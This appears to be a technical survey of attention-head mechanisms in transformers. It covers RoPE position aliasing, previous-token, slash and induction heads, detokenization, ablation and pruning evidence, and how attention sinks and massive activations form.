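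*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, then for any set of frequencies, infinitely many distances have logits within any chosen margin of the maximum. This result is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' theorem because it fixes the vectors and lets the text grow without limit, while theirs fixes the text length and then chooses vectors long enough for it.

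The near-repeats also occur in practice. Du and colleagues averaged the attention map of one previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B over 100 passages of 4,096 tokens. Besides the expected line, they found many fainter parallel lines at larger distances, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals. Their method, WavePrune, eliminates these ghosts by removing each pair's contribution beyond the distance at which the pair completes its first turn. WavePrune raised Qwen3-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0 without retraining, and it helped four of the five models they tested. At least some slash patterns therefore seem to be harmful side effects of the rotation.

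*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) uses "position aliasing" only when the same query and key receive numerically equal scores at two distances. It uses "position inversion" when the farther distance scores higher, as distance 7 does over distance 2 in the single-frequency example. Du and colleagues also call near-ties "aliasing".

### What happens without position encoding?

If a model has no position encoding, a head in its first layer cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a three-token text made of BOS followed by the same word twice. The second and third tokens have identical embeddings and therefore identical keys, so the third token must give them equal attention. BOS also receives a little attention, so each gets less than half. The same example rules out a head that attends only to the current token.

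The proof covers one head in isolation and assumes that the two copies of the word enter it as identical vectors. After one layer of masked attention, their residual-stream vectors can differ, and a head in the next layer can use the difference. For example, if an earlier head attends equally to every token so far, BOS makes up half of its average at the second token but only a third at the third token.

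GPT-2 small uses the mask in much the same way, although it has position embeddings. Its early heads compute a finer position signal than the averaged embeddings provide, and its previous-token heads use that signal. The result of Barbero and colleagues therefore rules out a shortcut within a single layer but not a route through several layers. They state this limit and cite earlier work showing that a transformer without position encoding can in principle recover positions from the causal mask.

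### Which frequencies do trained models use?

If heads use this construction, previous-token heads should rely on fast rotations, which separate neighbouring tokens best. To check this, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, on ten quotations from Shakespeare. The product of a pair's query and key lengths limits how much it can raise or lower the score.

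In every layer, the slowest pairs are longest on average. Fast pairs stand out mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer rely on them heavily, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one. A head in the last layer that uses fast pairs also attends to the current token. Llama 3.1 8B similarly relies more on slow frequencies, and one of its last-layer heads uses fast ones to attend to the current token. These last-layer heads fit the sharply local attention that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the final layers of several models.

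Barbero and colleagues also compared the logits with the largest values that the lengths of the queries and keys allow, because high use of a frequency does not prove that the head follows the construction. A logit reaches this limit only if the query and key line up perfectly. In the two heads that attend to the current token, the logit typically reaches 70% to 90% of the limit.

The previous-token head is further from the ideal. On the seven tokens reported, its logit for the previous token reaches only 18% to 45% of the limit. Barbero and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning a different rotation for each pair. Still, the previous token's logit exceeds the current token's by at least 10.6, which makes its attention weight at least about 40,000 times larger. The head can therefore produce a sharp line without closely matching the construction.

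A slow pair, which rotates very little across thousands of tokens, gives almost the same score at any distance, so it can respond to content rather than position. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports a similar division in a toy model with RoPE, where the slow pairs hold the features that don't depend on position.

One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Fast rotations pick out the previous position. One slow pair, turning by about 0.0002 radians per token, raises the score of BOS and lowers that of other tokens. BOS gets a logit of about 2, an apostrophe in the previous position gets about 7, and everything else gets between about 0 and −12. Over Gemma's 8,000-token context, the slow pair makes only about a quarter turn, so the preference for BOS is fairly stable.

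Barbero and colleagues expect such content matching to fail in sufficiently long texts, because even slow rotations add up over long distances. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* points out that their proof covers only a single frequency.

The fastest rotations may be helpful but not essential. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with different encodings and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On Wikipedia, perplexity was 4.463 with ordinary RoPE, 4.459 without the fastest quarter of the frequencies, and 4.859 without any position encoding. On a second dataset, removing the fastest quarter raised perplexity slightly, from 6.443 to 6.468. Removing the frequencies best suited to finding the previous token therefore had little effect on perplexity, though the comparison does not show how the altered models find that token.

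### Traces of the mechanism in the weights

If learned embeddings and RoPE lead to different mechanisms, the difference should be visible in a head's weights. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for it in the matrix that combines W_Q and W_K and determines how well any query vector matches any key vector. This matrix can stretch or rotate vectors, and Li used its eigenvalues to measure how much it rotates them.

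In each of seven models, Li took the five strongest previous-token heads and ranked them by this measure among all the model's heads. Their median rank was between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three RoPE models, and between the 14th and 23rd in three models with learned position embeddings, including GPT-2 small. In BLOOM, which instead adds a bias based on distance directly to the attention scores, it was at the 26th. All three RoPE models therefore ranked above the other four, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That is as strong as the evidence can be with seven models.

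Li suggests that heads in models with learned embeddings match the vectors of adjacent positions. The averaging test makes it unlikely that GPT-2's L4H11 matches the original position embeddings. Matching information that earlier heads added to the residual stream would give the same low rotation score, so the weights and the averaging test are compatible.

Li also tested the RoPE mechanism causally, by removing the part of each pair's score that distinguishes a token ahead from one behind. In the worked example, the logit 10·cos(r − 1) equals 5.4·cos(r) + 8.4·sin(r), and the sine term is that part. Removing it leaves 5.4·cos(r), which peaks at distance 0, so the head would attend to the current token instead of the previous one.

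Doing this to a previous-token head chosen in advance eliminated induction (copying from earlier repetitions, which depends on such heads) in all three RoPE models. However, small two-layer models trained from scratch under similar restrictions still learned the task, only more slowly, so a position encoding appears to make one solution easy to find but not to rule out others.

### Slash patterns at any distance

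*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to slash patterns in general. They studied Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. For each head and each distance Δ, they averaged the attention weights on the line Δ steps below the main diagonal, leaving out the first four positions because these attract unusually high attention. A head counts as "slash-dominant" at Δ if this average reaches a threshold, set at 0.1 for short distances.

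This criterion is loose, since a head can meet it while giving 90% of its attention to other tokens. All three models have heads that meet it at distances below 5, including 0 (the main diagonal).

Cheng and colleagues tested whether these lines depend on the text by replacing the prompts with 6,000 random tokens. The average weight on the lines was generally similar or higher, and in most heads it stayed above half its original value. Since random tokens have no grammar or topic, the heads must be finding their targets largely by position.

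The queries and keys before rotation explain why. Cheng and colleagues collected all of a head's queries into one matrix and all its keys into another, then measured how close each matrix is to rank one, where all rows lie along a single line. Their measure was the share of the total squared length that lies along the best-fitting direction. In each model, this share exceeded 0.9 for either the queries or the keys, averaged over the slash-dominant heads, and it was lower for heads in general. The incoming residual-stream vectors varied much more, so the heads must discard most of the differences between tokens.

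The mechanism is clearest in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all share a component along one axis. W_Q and W_K pick out this component and largely discard the rest. Qwen2.5 adds a fixed bias vector to every query and every key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the uniformity of its queries and keys to the large size of these biases.

If queries and keys are nearly constant, the logit for a token r positions back is approximately

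Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l r + φ_l)

where θ_l is the frequency of pair l, A_l is the product of the query's and key's lengths in that pair, and φ_l depends on the angle between them. The construction of Barbero and colleagues is the special case φ_l = −θ_l Δ, in which all the cosines peak together at distance Δ. In real heads they need only add up to a higher total there than elsewhere. The formula is exact only if both queries and keys are constant, whereas the measurements show that at least one of them is close to rank one. Content can therefore still shift the weights somewhat.

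Cheng and colleagues divided the frequencies into high, medium and low bands and stopped the rotation of six pairs in one band at a time to see which terms matter. Disabling high frequencies lowered the average weight on the line in all three models. Disabling medium frequencies had a milder effect, and disabling low frequencies had the smallest. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues' finding that previous-token heads favor fast rotations, but here the medium frequencies also contribute.

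In Qwen2.5, three heads in the first three layers also have lines at much larger distances of 804, 937 and 1,934 tokens. These lines persist on random prompts, and the queries and keys are again nearly constant. However, the lines are very faint. Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001 for distances from 500 to 5,000. In a text of 6,000 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would average about 0.0004 at distance 937, so a line at the threshold is less than three times as strong as even attention would produce.

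These faint lines might carry information over long distances, as Cheng and colleagues suggest for slash patterns in general. They might also be ghosts like those Du and colleagues removed from Qwen3-8B. High frequencies matter most for the distant lines too, and a fast-rotating pair of dimensions has completed many full turns by distance 937. The rotations could plausibly come close to an earlier alignment by chance, though neither study tests that explanation on these heads.

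Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a previous-token head under similar conditions. Their model is a simplified transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward blocks. It receives a sequence of inputs, each followed by its label, and must predict the label of a final input. This requires the first layer to copy each input to the position of the label right after it, and the second to find the label whose input matches the final one. During training, gradient descent first makes the first-layer head attend almost entirely to the previous token, and the second layer then learns to match the inputs.

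The result depends heavily on its assumptions. All token embeddings share a common component, and the first layer can compute its attention only from that component, so only position can distinguish one token from another. The cosines of the frequencies acting on the common component must add up to one value at distance zero and a lower, almost constant value at every other distance within the text. The remaining frequencies must be extremely low. Training adjusts only part of the query weights, one layer at a time, while the keys, values and outputs stay fixed.

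Cheng and colleagues plotted the corresponding sums of cosines for the most active frequencies in the three real models and found a similar spike, which makes that assumption more credible. The task is more artificial, because the token the first layer needs is always one position back. The proof extends to a larger distance Δ if the needed token is always Δ positions back. In ordinary text, the previous token is often useful, but there is no comparable regularity at a distance of 937, so the proof does not explain why Qwen2.5 has a line there.

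## What do previous-token and other diagonal heads contribute?

The attention pattern of a previous-token head looks much the same on every text, so it shows little about what the head is for. The head copies information from each position to the next, and its contribution depends on how later components use that information. The best-understood use is copying repeated text. Another proposed use is joining the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split.

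### Copying a repeated name

Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and every word is a single token. "Dursley" is a good guess for the next token because it followed "Mrs" before. A head at the second "Mrs" could easily find the earlier one by matching identical tokens, but it needs the token after the first "Mrs".

Elhage and colleagues described a circuit of two heads in different layers that solves this problem. First, a previous-token head marks each position with the token that came before it. An induction head in a later layer then searches the marks for the current token, "Mrs":

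| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Does the mark match "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | yes |
| 3 | smiled | Dursley | no |
| 4 | . | smiled | no |
| 5 | Mrs | . | no |

The induction head attends to position 2, reads the token there and raises the probability of "Dursley".

In the formula for the attention scores, the mark adds a term that compares the current token i with the token before j:

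x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (W_O′ W_V′ x_{j−1})

W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the previous-token head, and W_Q and W_K to the induction head. The induction head computes its keys from the previous-token head's output, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. A one-layer model can't do this, since the key at "Dursley" would contain no information about "Mrs".

Induction heads can also produce a slash pattern. If a passage of s tokens is immediately repeated, each token in the second copy attends s − 1 positions back. The offset of this diagonal depends on the length of the passage, whereas a previous-token head's diagonal is always one position back.

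### Evidence for the circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in the weights of a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. They measured how strongly the queries, keys and values of each second-layer head read from the output of each first-layer head, and found a clear link between one previous-token head and the keys of several second-layer heads.

They then tested two predictions about those second-layer heads. The matrix in the term above should match each token with itself, and the head's W_V and W_O should raise the probability of whatever token it attends to. Both properties should produce mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive values on both measures. The heads also attended to the right positions when the input was a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so their behavior did not depend on which words usually occur together.

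A software bug had hidden some of the links between heads. The corrected measurements show that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to several recent tokens. Real induction heads may therefore match longer stretches of text than the simplest version of the circuit, in which each token is marked with only the one before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how the circuit affects a model's predictions. They measured in-context learning, broadly defined as the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, as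 a geometric average, at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same period as this abrupt growth, and one-layer models showed neither the growth nor the heads.

They then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

k_j′ = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. The change adds information about the previous token to the keys, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models lack information about the preceding token, although mixed keys could also help with other tasks that depend on adjacent tokens.

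Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from small trained models. In the models without feed-forward blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning as they measured it. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks, where those blocks may interact with the heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, which have up to 13 billion parameters.

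The order in which heads develop during training also fits the circuit. In the two-layer attention-only model studied in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024), previous-token heads develop in the stage just before induction heads.

### Moving one mark in GPT-2

Some induction heads don't need a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, a model that adds position embeddings to the residual stream. When a token such as "Mrs" repeats, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one. Models that use only RoPE cannot use this method, because RoPE puts no position embeddings in the residual stream.

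GPT-2 small nevertheless uses previous-token heads for copying, as shown by an intervention on L4H11, its sharpest previous-token head. The prompt gets the model to repeat a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja", so after "ninja" the model normally predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. L4H11 normally marks the position of "turtle" as preceded by "ninja". The intervention redirects the head's attention so that the position of "pirate" gets this mark instead, and it doubles the head's output. The model then predicts "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%.

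The text has not changed, so the new prediction must come from the altered output of L4H11. Without the doubling, the probabilities barely change. One likely reason is that the weaker previous-token heads in earlier layers still mark "turtle" correctly, and L4H11 has to outweigh them. The experiment used a single prompt and an unnaturally strong signal, so it shows that the model can use L4H11's marks for copying, but not how much it normally relies on them.

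### How important is copying?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They based this partly on evidence that some of these heads do more than copy exact sequences. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model also attended to the corresponding words in a translation. When given lines of text labelled by category, another head attended to earlier examples of the correct category about 65% of the time.

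More recent work suggests a narrower role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt illustrates. For example, after several pairs of countries and capitals, their output might represent "give the capital". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer illustrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely.

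Yin and Steinhardt then ablated both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replacing each head's output with its average. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples of the task in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

Some heads scored fairly highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers repeated the test of removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads.

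Yin and Steinhardt measured something different from Olsson and colleagues, so their results conflict less with the earlier ablations than they may seem to. On the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Copying helps predict ordinary text, but many of the tasks with examples require an answer that is not in the prompt.

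Induction heads could still be a necessary step in training. Many of the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied behaved like induction heads earlier in training and then gradually changed. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by training a model with a loss that rewarded copying less. They excluded a token from the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens, which indicates how often copying can help predict the next token.

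The one-billion-parameter model trained to copy less was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. In a shorter control run, excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for the model trained to copy less.

Yet that model did almost as well on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed those examples, the model trained to copy less scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model had apparently been getting some of its answers by copying.

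The method weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them, and the main comparison uses one training run per model, so the results can't show that a model could learn these tasks with no copying at all. They do make it unlikely that strong induction heads must suddenly appear before a model can learn the tasks.

Marks containing only the previous token also cannot determine what comes after "Mrs" if both "Dursley" and "Potter" have followed it earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues saw a related error in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Potter" appears after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". The model's prediction of "Potter" got worse as induction heads formed.

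*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests copying when the same token can have different successors depending on the context. It identifies "context matching" heads, which help with this ambiguity by using more of the context. Disabling them made induction heads attend to the correct successor less often, and did more damage than disabling an equal number of random heads. Induction heads therefore need more than previous-token heads for this kind of copying.

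### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers split many less common words into pieces. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used to test BERT, about 8% of words were split. The same word may be split in one place and left whole in another. In one tokenizer described by Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one, for instance after an opening quotation mark. The token "alph" means little on its own, so the model has to combine it with "R" to recognize the name.

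The proposed explanation, often called detokenization, is that heads in early layers bring the pieces together and feed-forward blocks recognize the combination. A previous-token head is well suited to the first step. If it puts all its attention on the previous token, the input to a neuron in the next feed-forward block includes

w·x_i + w·(W_O W_V x_{i−1})

where w is the neuron's vector of input weights. The first term depends on the current token and the second on the one before.

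Suppose "alph" contributes 1 to the first term, "R" contributes 1 to the second, and the neuron subtracts a fixed 1.5. The total is 0.5 for "R" followed by "alph", and −0.5 if only one of the two is present. So the neuron is active mainly for the complete name, and the block can add a vector for "Ralph" at the position of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues compare this arrangement to a convolution, which computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs, with separate weights for each distance. The two are mathematically equivalent if there is a head for each distance. The window can also grow with depth, since two previous-token heads in successive layers can carry information two positions forward. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is one reason they often saw previous-token heads, but not heads that attend to the token two back.

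They also observed neurons, about 5% of the way through larger models, that often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Such neurons need information about neighbouring tokens. This could come from a previous-token head or from a head that spreads its attention over several recent tokens, and the observation does not distinguish between them.

Some evidence suggests that previous-token heads help with common sequences before they take part in copying. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer model and found that the heads that later became previous-token heads were involved early in training in predicting short sequences of tokens that often occur together, but had taken on other roles by the end. That model has no feed-forward blocks, so it cannot combine word pieces in the way described above.

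Copying can also help with split words by completing a word that has already appeared in the text. For example, Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at the token "R", attend to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". Detokenization would instead combine pieces that the model has already read, and it would also have to work for a word that appears only once.

### Neighbours or grammar?

Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so a head can seem to follow grammar when it only attends to a neighbour. Clark and colleagues checked for this in BERT using newspaper sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. For each word, they took the other word that a head attended to most as that head's prediction, leaving out CLS and SEP. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best head's predictions with those made by the best fixed distance, such as always choosing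 the next word.

| Relation (example) | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noun compound ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Adjective and noun ("red car") | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Verb and particle ("gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner and noun ("the old car") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Direct object and verb ("ate the cake") | 86.8% | 40.0% |

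The verb-particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but always choosing the word to the left is nearly as accurate. For direct objects, the best fixed choice is the word two positions to the left, which is right only 40% of the time because the number of words between verb and object varies. The direct-object head is right more than twice as often, so it must use more than distance.

A strictly diagonal head always attends at one distance, so it can never beat the best fixed-distance baseline, and it can follow grammar only where related words are reliably the same distance apart. The large gaps in the table must come from heads whose attention distance changes with the sentence, even if their maps sometimes look diagonal. In the translation head that Olsson and colleagues found, for example, the high weights lie roughly along a diagonal, but the line bends where the two languages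 differ in word order or in the number of tokens per word.

The 0.2-point gap between head 10 in layer 4 and the next-word rule on noun compounds does not show that the head simply attends to the next word, because the head and the rule could be correct on different compounds. The same head is also the best one for passive auxiliaries, where it beats the next-word rule by 42 points.

Beating a fixed-distance rule also doesn't prove that a head represents grammar. Attending to the nearest verb on the left would work well for direct objects without any analysis of the sentence. No single head does well across all relations. The best one is right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word, and Clark and colleagues conclude that individual heads do not capture sentence structure as a whole.

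### Can models do without these heads?

Pruning studies remove heads permanently to see how many a model needs. Earlier work, including a 2019 study by Voita and others, found that transformers can lose most of their heads with little drop in performance. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) asked whether the same heads always survive. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine language tasks and pruned the resulting models.

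They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's loss was to removing it. They then repeatedly removed the least important heads and feed-forward blocks while the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They did this five times for each task, changing only the random starting weights of the final, task-specific layer.

Different heads survived in each of the five runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the procedure could have removed many of them with about equal success. Random selections of the same number of heads and blocks mostly performed about as well as the surviving ones. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that meaningful attention patterns do not explain the success of the surviving parts.

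We would expect this kind of instability if several heads provide the same information. BERT-base has four heads that attend mostly to the previous token, and losing one may matter little while the others remain. But these results concern tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, so they do not show that a model could still copy text without its previous-token heads.

Removing a single head from models that generate text also gives mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in several small models and compared the loss of copying ability with the effect of disabling each of 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, smaller in Pythia-410M, and weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models. Disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much damage or more. In GPT-2, other induction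 heads may have compensated for the disabled one.

Removing all heads of one type at once avoids this problem. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did this in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In the test, a pair of random tokens appears once in a sequence of 256 tokens. The first token of the pair then appears again at the end, and the model must predict the second. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about zero in all three models.

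The intact models had low accuracy on this task, at 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80%. This is far above chance for a choice among about 9,900 tokens, but it leaves little room for accuracy to fall. On 2,000 sequences, 1% accuracy means about 20 correct answers. Removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy in OLMoE, so some of the loss there is not specific to previous-token heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that ablation tests can easily mislead. The output matrix W_O mixes the contributions of a layer's heads, so an ablation must zero a head's output before W_O is applied. On a copying task, a common but incorrect method gave results almost unrelated to those of the correct method, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

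Xu's ablations do act before W_O, but Huang also recommends measuring the probability of the correct answer, which can still change when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the models without previous-token heads had lost the ability to copy, or whether the correct token had only become slightly less likely than another token.

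## How do vertical stripes on the first token and on special tokens form?

A vertical stripe requires only one key that scores higher than the rest with nearly every query, whereas a previous-token head has to match each query to a different key.

The softmax determines how much higher. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 ordinary keys, all with logit 0, and to one sink key with logit s. Each ordinary key adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so the sink's weight is

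e^s / (1,000 + e^s)

At s = 7, the sink takes about 52% of the attention, and at s = 10, about 96%. The lead it needs depends on the length of the text:

| Sink's logit | 100 ordinary keys | 1,000 ordinary keys | 10,000 ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 7 | 92% | 52% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 96% | 69% |

Every tenfold increase in the number of keys raises the required logit by about 2.3. This may be one reason sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer.

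A head with a strong sink can still attend mostly to another token if that token's key matches the query well enough. For example, with 1,000 ordinary keys, a sink at logit 10 and a relevant key at logit 12, the relevant key gets 88% of the attention and the sink gets 12%.

### Does the softmax cause the stripe?

A widely discussed explanation of sinks is that each row of attention weights must sum to one, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers.

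Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, and changed how they compute attention. With the ordinary softmax, the sink rate was 18.18%. In one variant, each weight was a sigmoid of its own score, so the weights in a row didn't have to sum to 1, and the sink rate fell to 0.44%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the rate rose to 30.24%. Dividing by the sum therefore seems to matter more than the exponential.

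The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the sigmoid without division lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the prediction loss only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. However, one variant that rescaled its rows but allowed negative weights also had almost no sinks. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks arise at least partly because raising one weight in a row must lower the others.

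### Why the first token?

The causal mask makes the first token the usual candidate for the stripe, since every later token can attend to it and it can attend only to itself. The requirement that attention weights sum to one does not determine which token gets the stripe.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* argues that the model recognizes the first token by its unmixed attention output. Later tokens average several value vectors, and the parts on which these disagree partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. If all value vectors have length 1 and the expected dot product of any two is c, the expected squared length of the output at position i is

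c + (1 − c) Σ_j A_ij²

With c = 0.2, this is 1 for the first token and 0.28 for a token that attends evenly to ten positions. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length falls more gradually, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. Length alone would barely distinguish the first two tokens, but the first token's output also points in a more consistent direction across texts.

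Several experiments support this explanation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* recounts an experiment from *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was prevented from attending to earlier tokens. Gu and colleagues trained models with windowed attention and found that, far into a text, the earliest token in the window did not become a sink. That token had itself already averaged over earlier tokens. When they let the first five tokens all attend to one another, the sink could form on any of the five.

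The first position also has no special status in Stable Diffusion 3, an image-generating transformer without a causal mask. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position was the strongest sink in less than 0.1% of cases.

A BOS token could instead attract the stripe because it has the same embedding in every text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* tested this by removing BOS. In Llama-3.1-8B, sinks became weaker in the first two layers, but from the third layer onwards the sink rate was 95.35% without BOS and 95.39% with it. In Mistral-7B, however, removing BOS lowered the overall rate from 87.45% to 1.87%.

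The paper attributes Mistral's dependence on BOS to training with windowed attention, where BOS soon falls outside the window. But Gu and colleagues' small models with windowed attention formed attention sinks on the first token even in texts without BOS, so windowed attention alone does not seem to produce this dependence.

### When do sinks appear in training?

Gu and colleagues trained their standard small model for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, delayed them and left them weaker even after extra training steps. When the team kept the number of steps fixed but used much less text, sinks did not form, and a further check suggested that overfitting was not the reason. Batch size made no difference.

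Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a stronger effect. The sink rate was 15.20% without it, 18.18% at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41.08% at 0.5. At 5.0, the rate fell to 0.01%, but that model had learned very little. Weight decay therefore encourages sinks, but they also form without it.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in models with 7 billion parameters. Its sink ratio is the share of heads with a strong sink anywhere in the first half of a text. This ratio was 18.6% at the lowest learning rate, peaked at 51.5% at the learning rate that gave the best predictions, and fell to 39.2% at twice that rate. Doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%.

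Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training is going, but one of their own runs contradicts this. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time raised the ratio from 46.0% to 56.8% and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

Training with a BOS token makes sinks form earlier. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* measured the sink rate in billion-parameter models trained with and without BOS. After 20 billion training tokens, the rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion, the rates were 77% and 80%. The paper's explanation is that the first position must both predict the next token and become a sink, and that the prediction is harder when the first token is an ordinary word.

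If so, removing the prediction loss at the first position should help sinks form. In the paper's experiments, removing it raised the sink rate at one learning rate and lowered it at two others, so the evidence for a conflict between the two jobs is mixed.

### A short key at the right angle

Gu and colleagues examined the resulting vectors in Llama-3-8B. After the first few layers, the first token's residual-stream vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. A short key might seem unlikely to get a high score. The score, however, also depends on the angle between query and key:

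q·k / √d = |q| |k| cos(q, k) / √d

Suppose d is 128 and the query has length 16. Ordinary keys have length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query, which gives a logit of about 1.4. A sink key half as long, with a cosine of 0.8, has a logit of about 11.3, so it would get 95% of the attention against 1,000 ordinary keys. These numbers are invented, but Gu and colleagues found that the first key in Llama-3-8B is also short and well aligned with most queries.

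The length of the value vector also affects where a sink forms. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with a fixed value vector. When that vector was zero, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. When it had length 20, 1.51% had a sink on the extra key and 25.88% had one on the first token.

### From an early feed-forward block to a stripe

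The first token's residual-stream vector has a large norm because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a few tokens' vectors. Sun and colleagues traced how these activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models, and covered Llama 2 7B in the most detail.

The process starts in an early feed-forward block. In these models, the block computes two sets of linear functions of its input, passes one set through a mild nonlinearity, multiplies the sets together and adds up the products. For tokens that develop massive activations, the nonlinearity changes almost nothing, so each output is a quadratic function of the input. In the affected dimensions, a single direction s dominates this function, and the output is approximately

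λ (s·h)²

where h is the rescaled input and λ is a large constant. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Squaring makes the block highly selective. In Llama 2 7B, h has 4,096 dimensions and length 64, so (s·h)² equals 4,096 times the squared cosine between s and h. If h points in a random direction, the cosine is typically about 1/64 and (s·h)² is about 1, whereas a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024.

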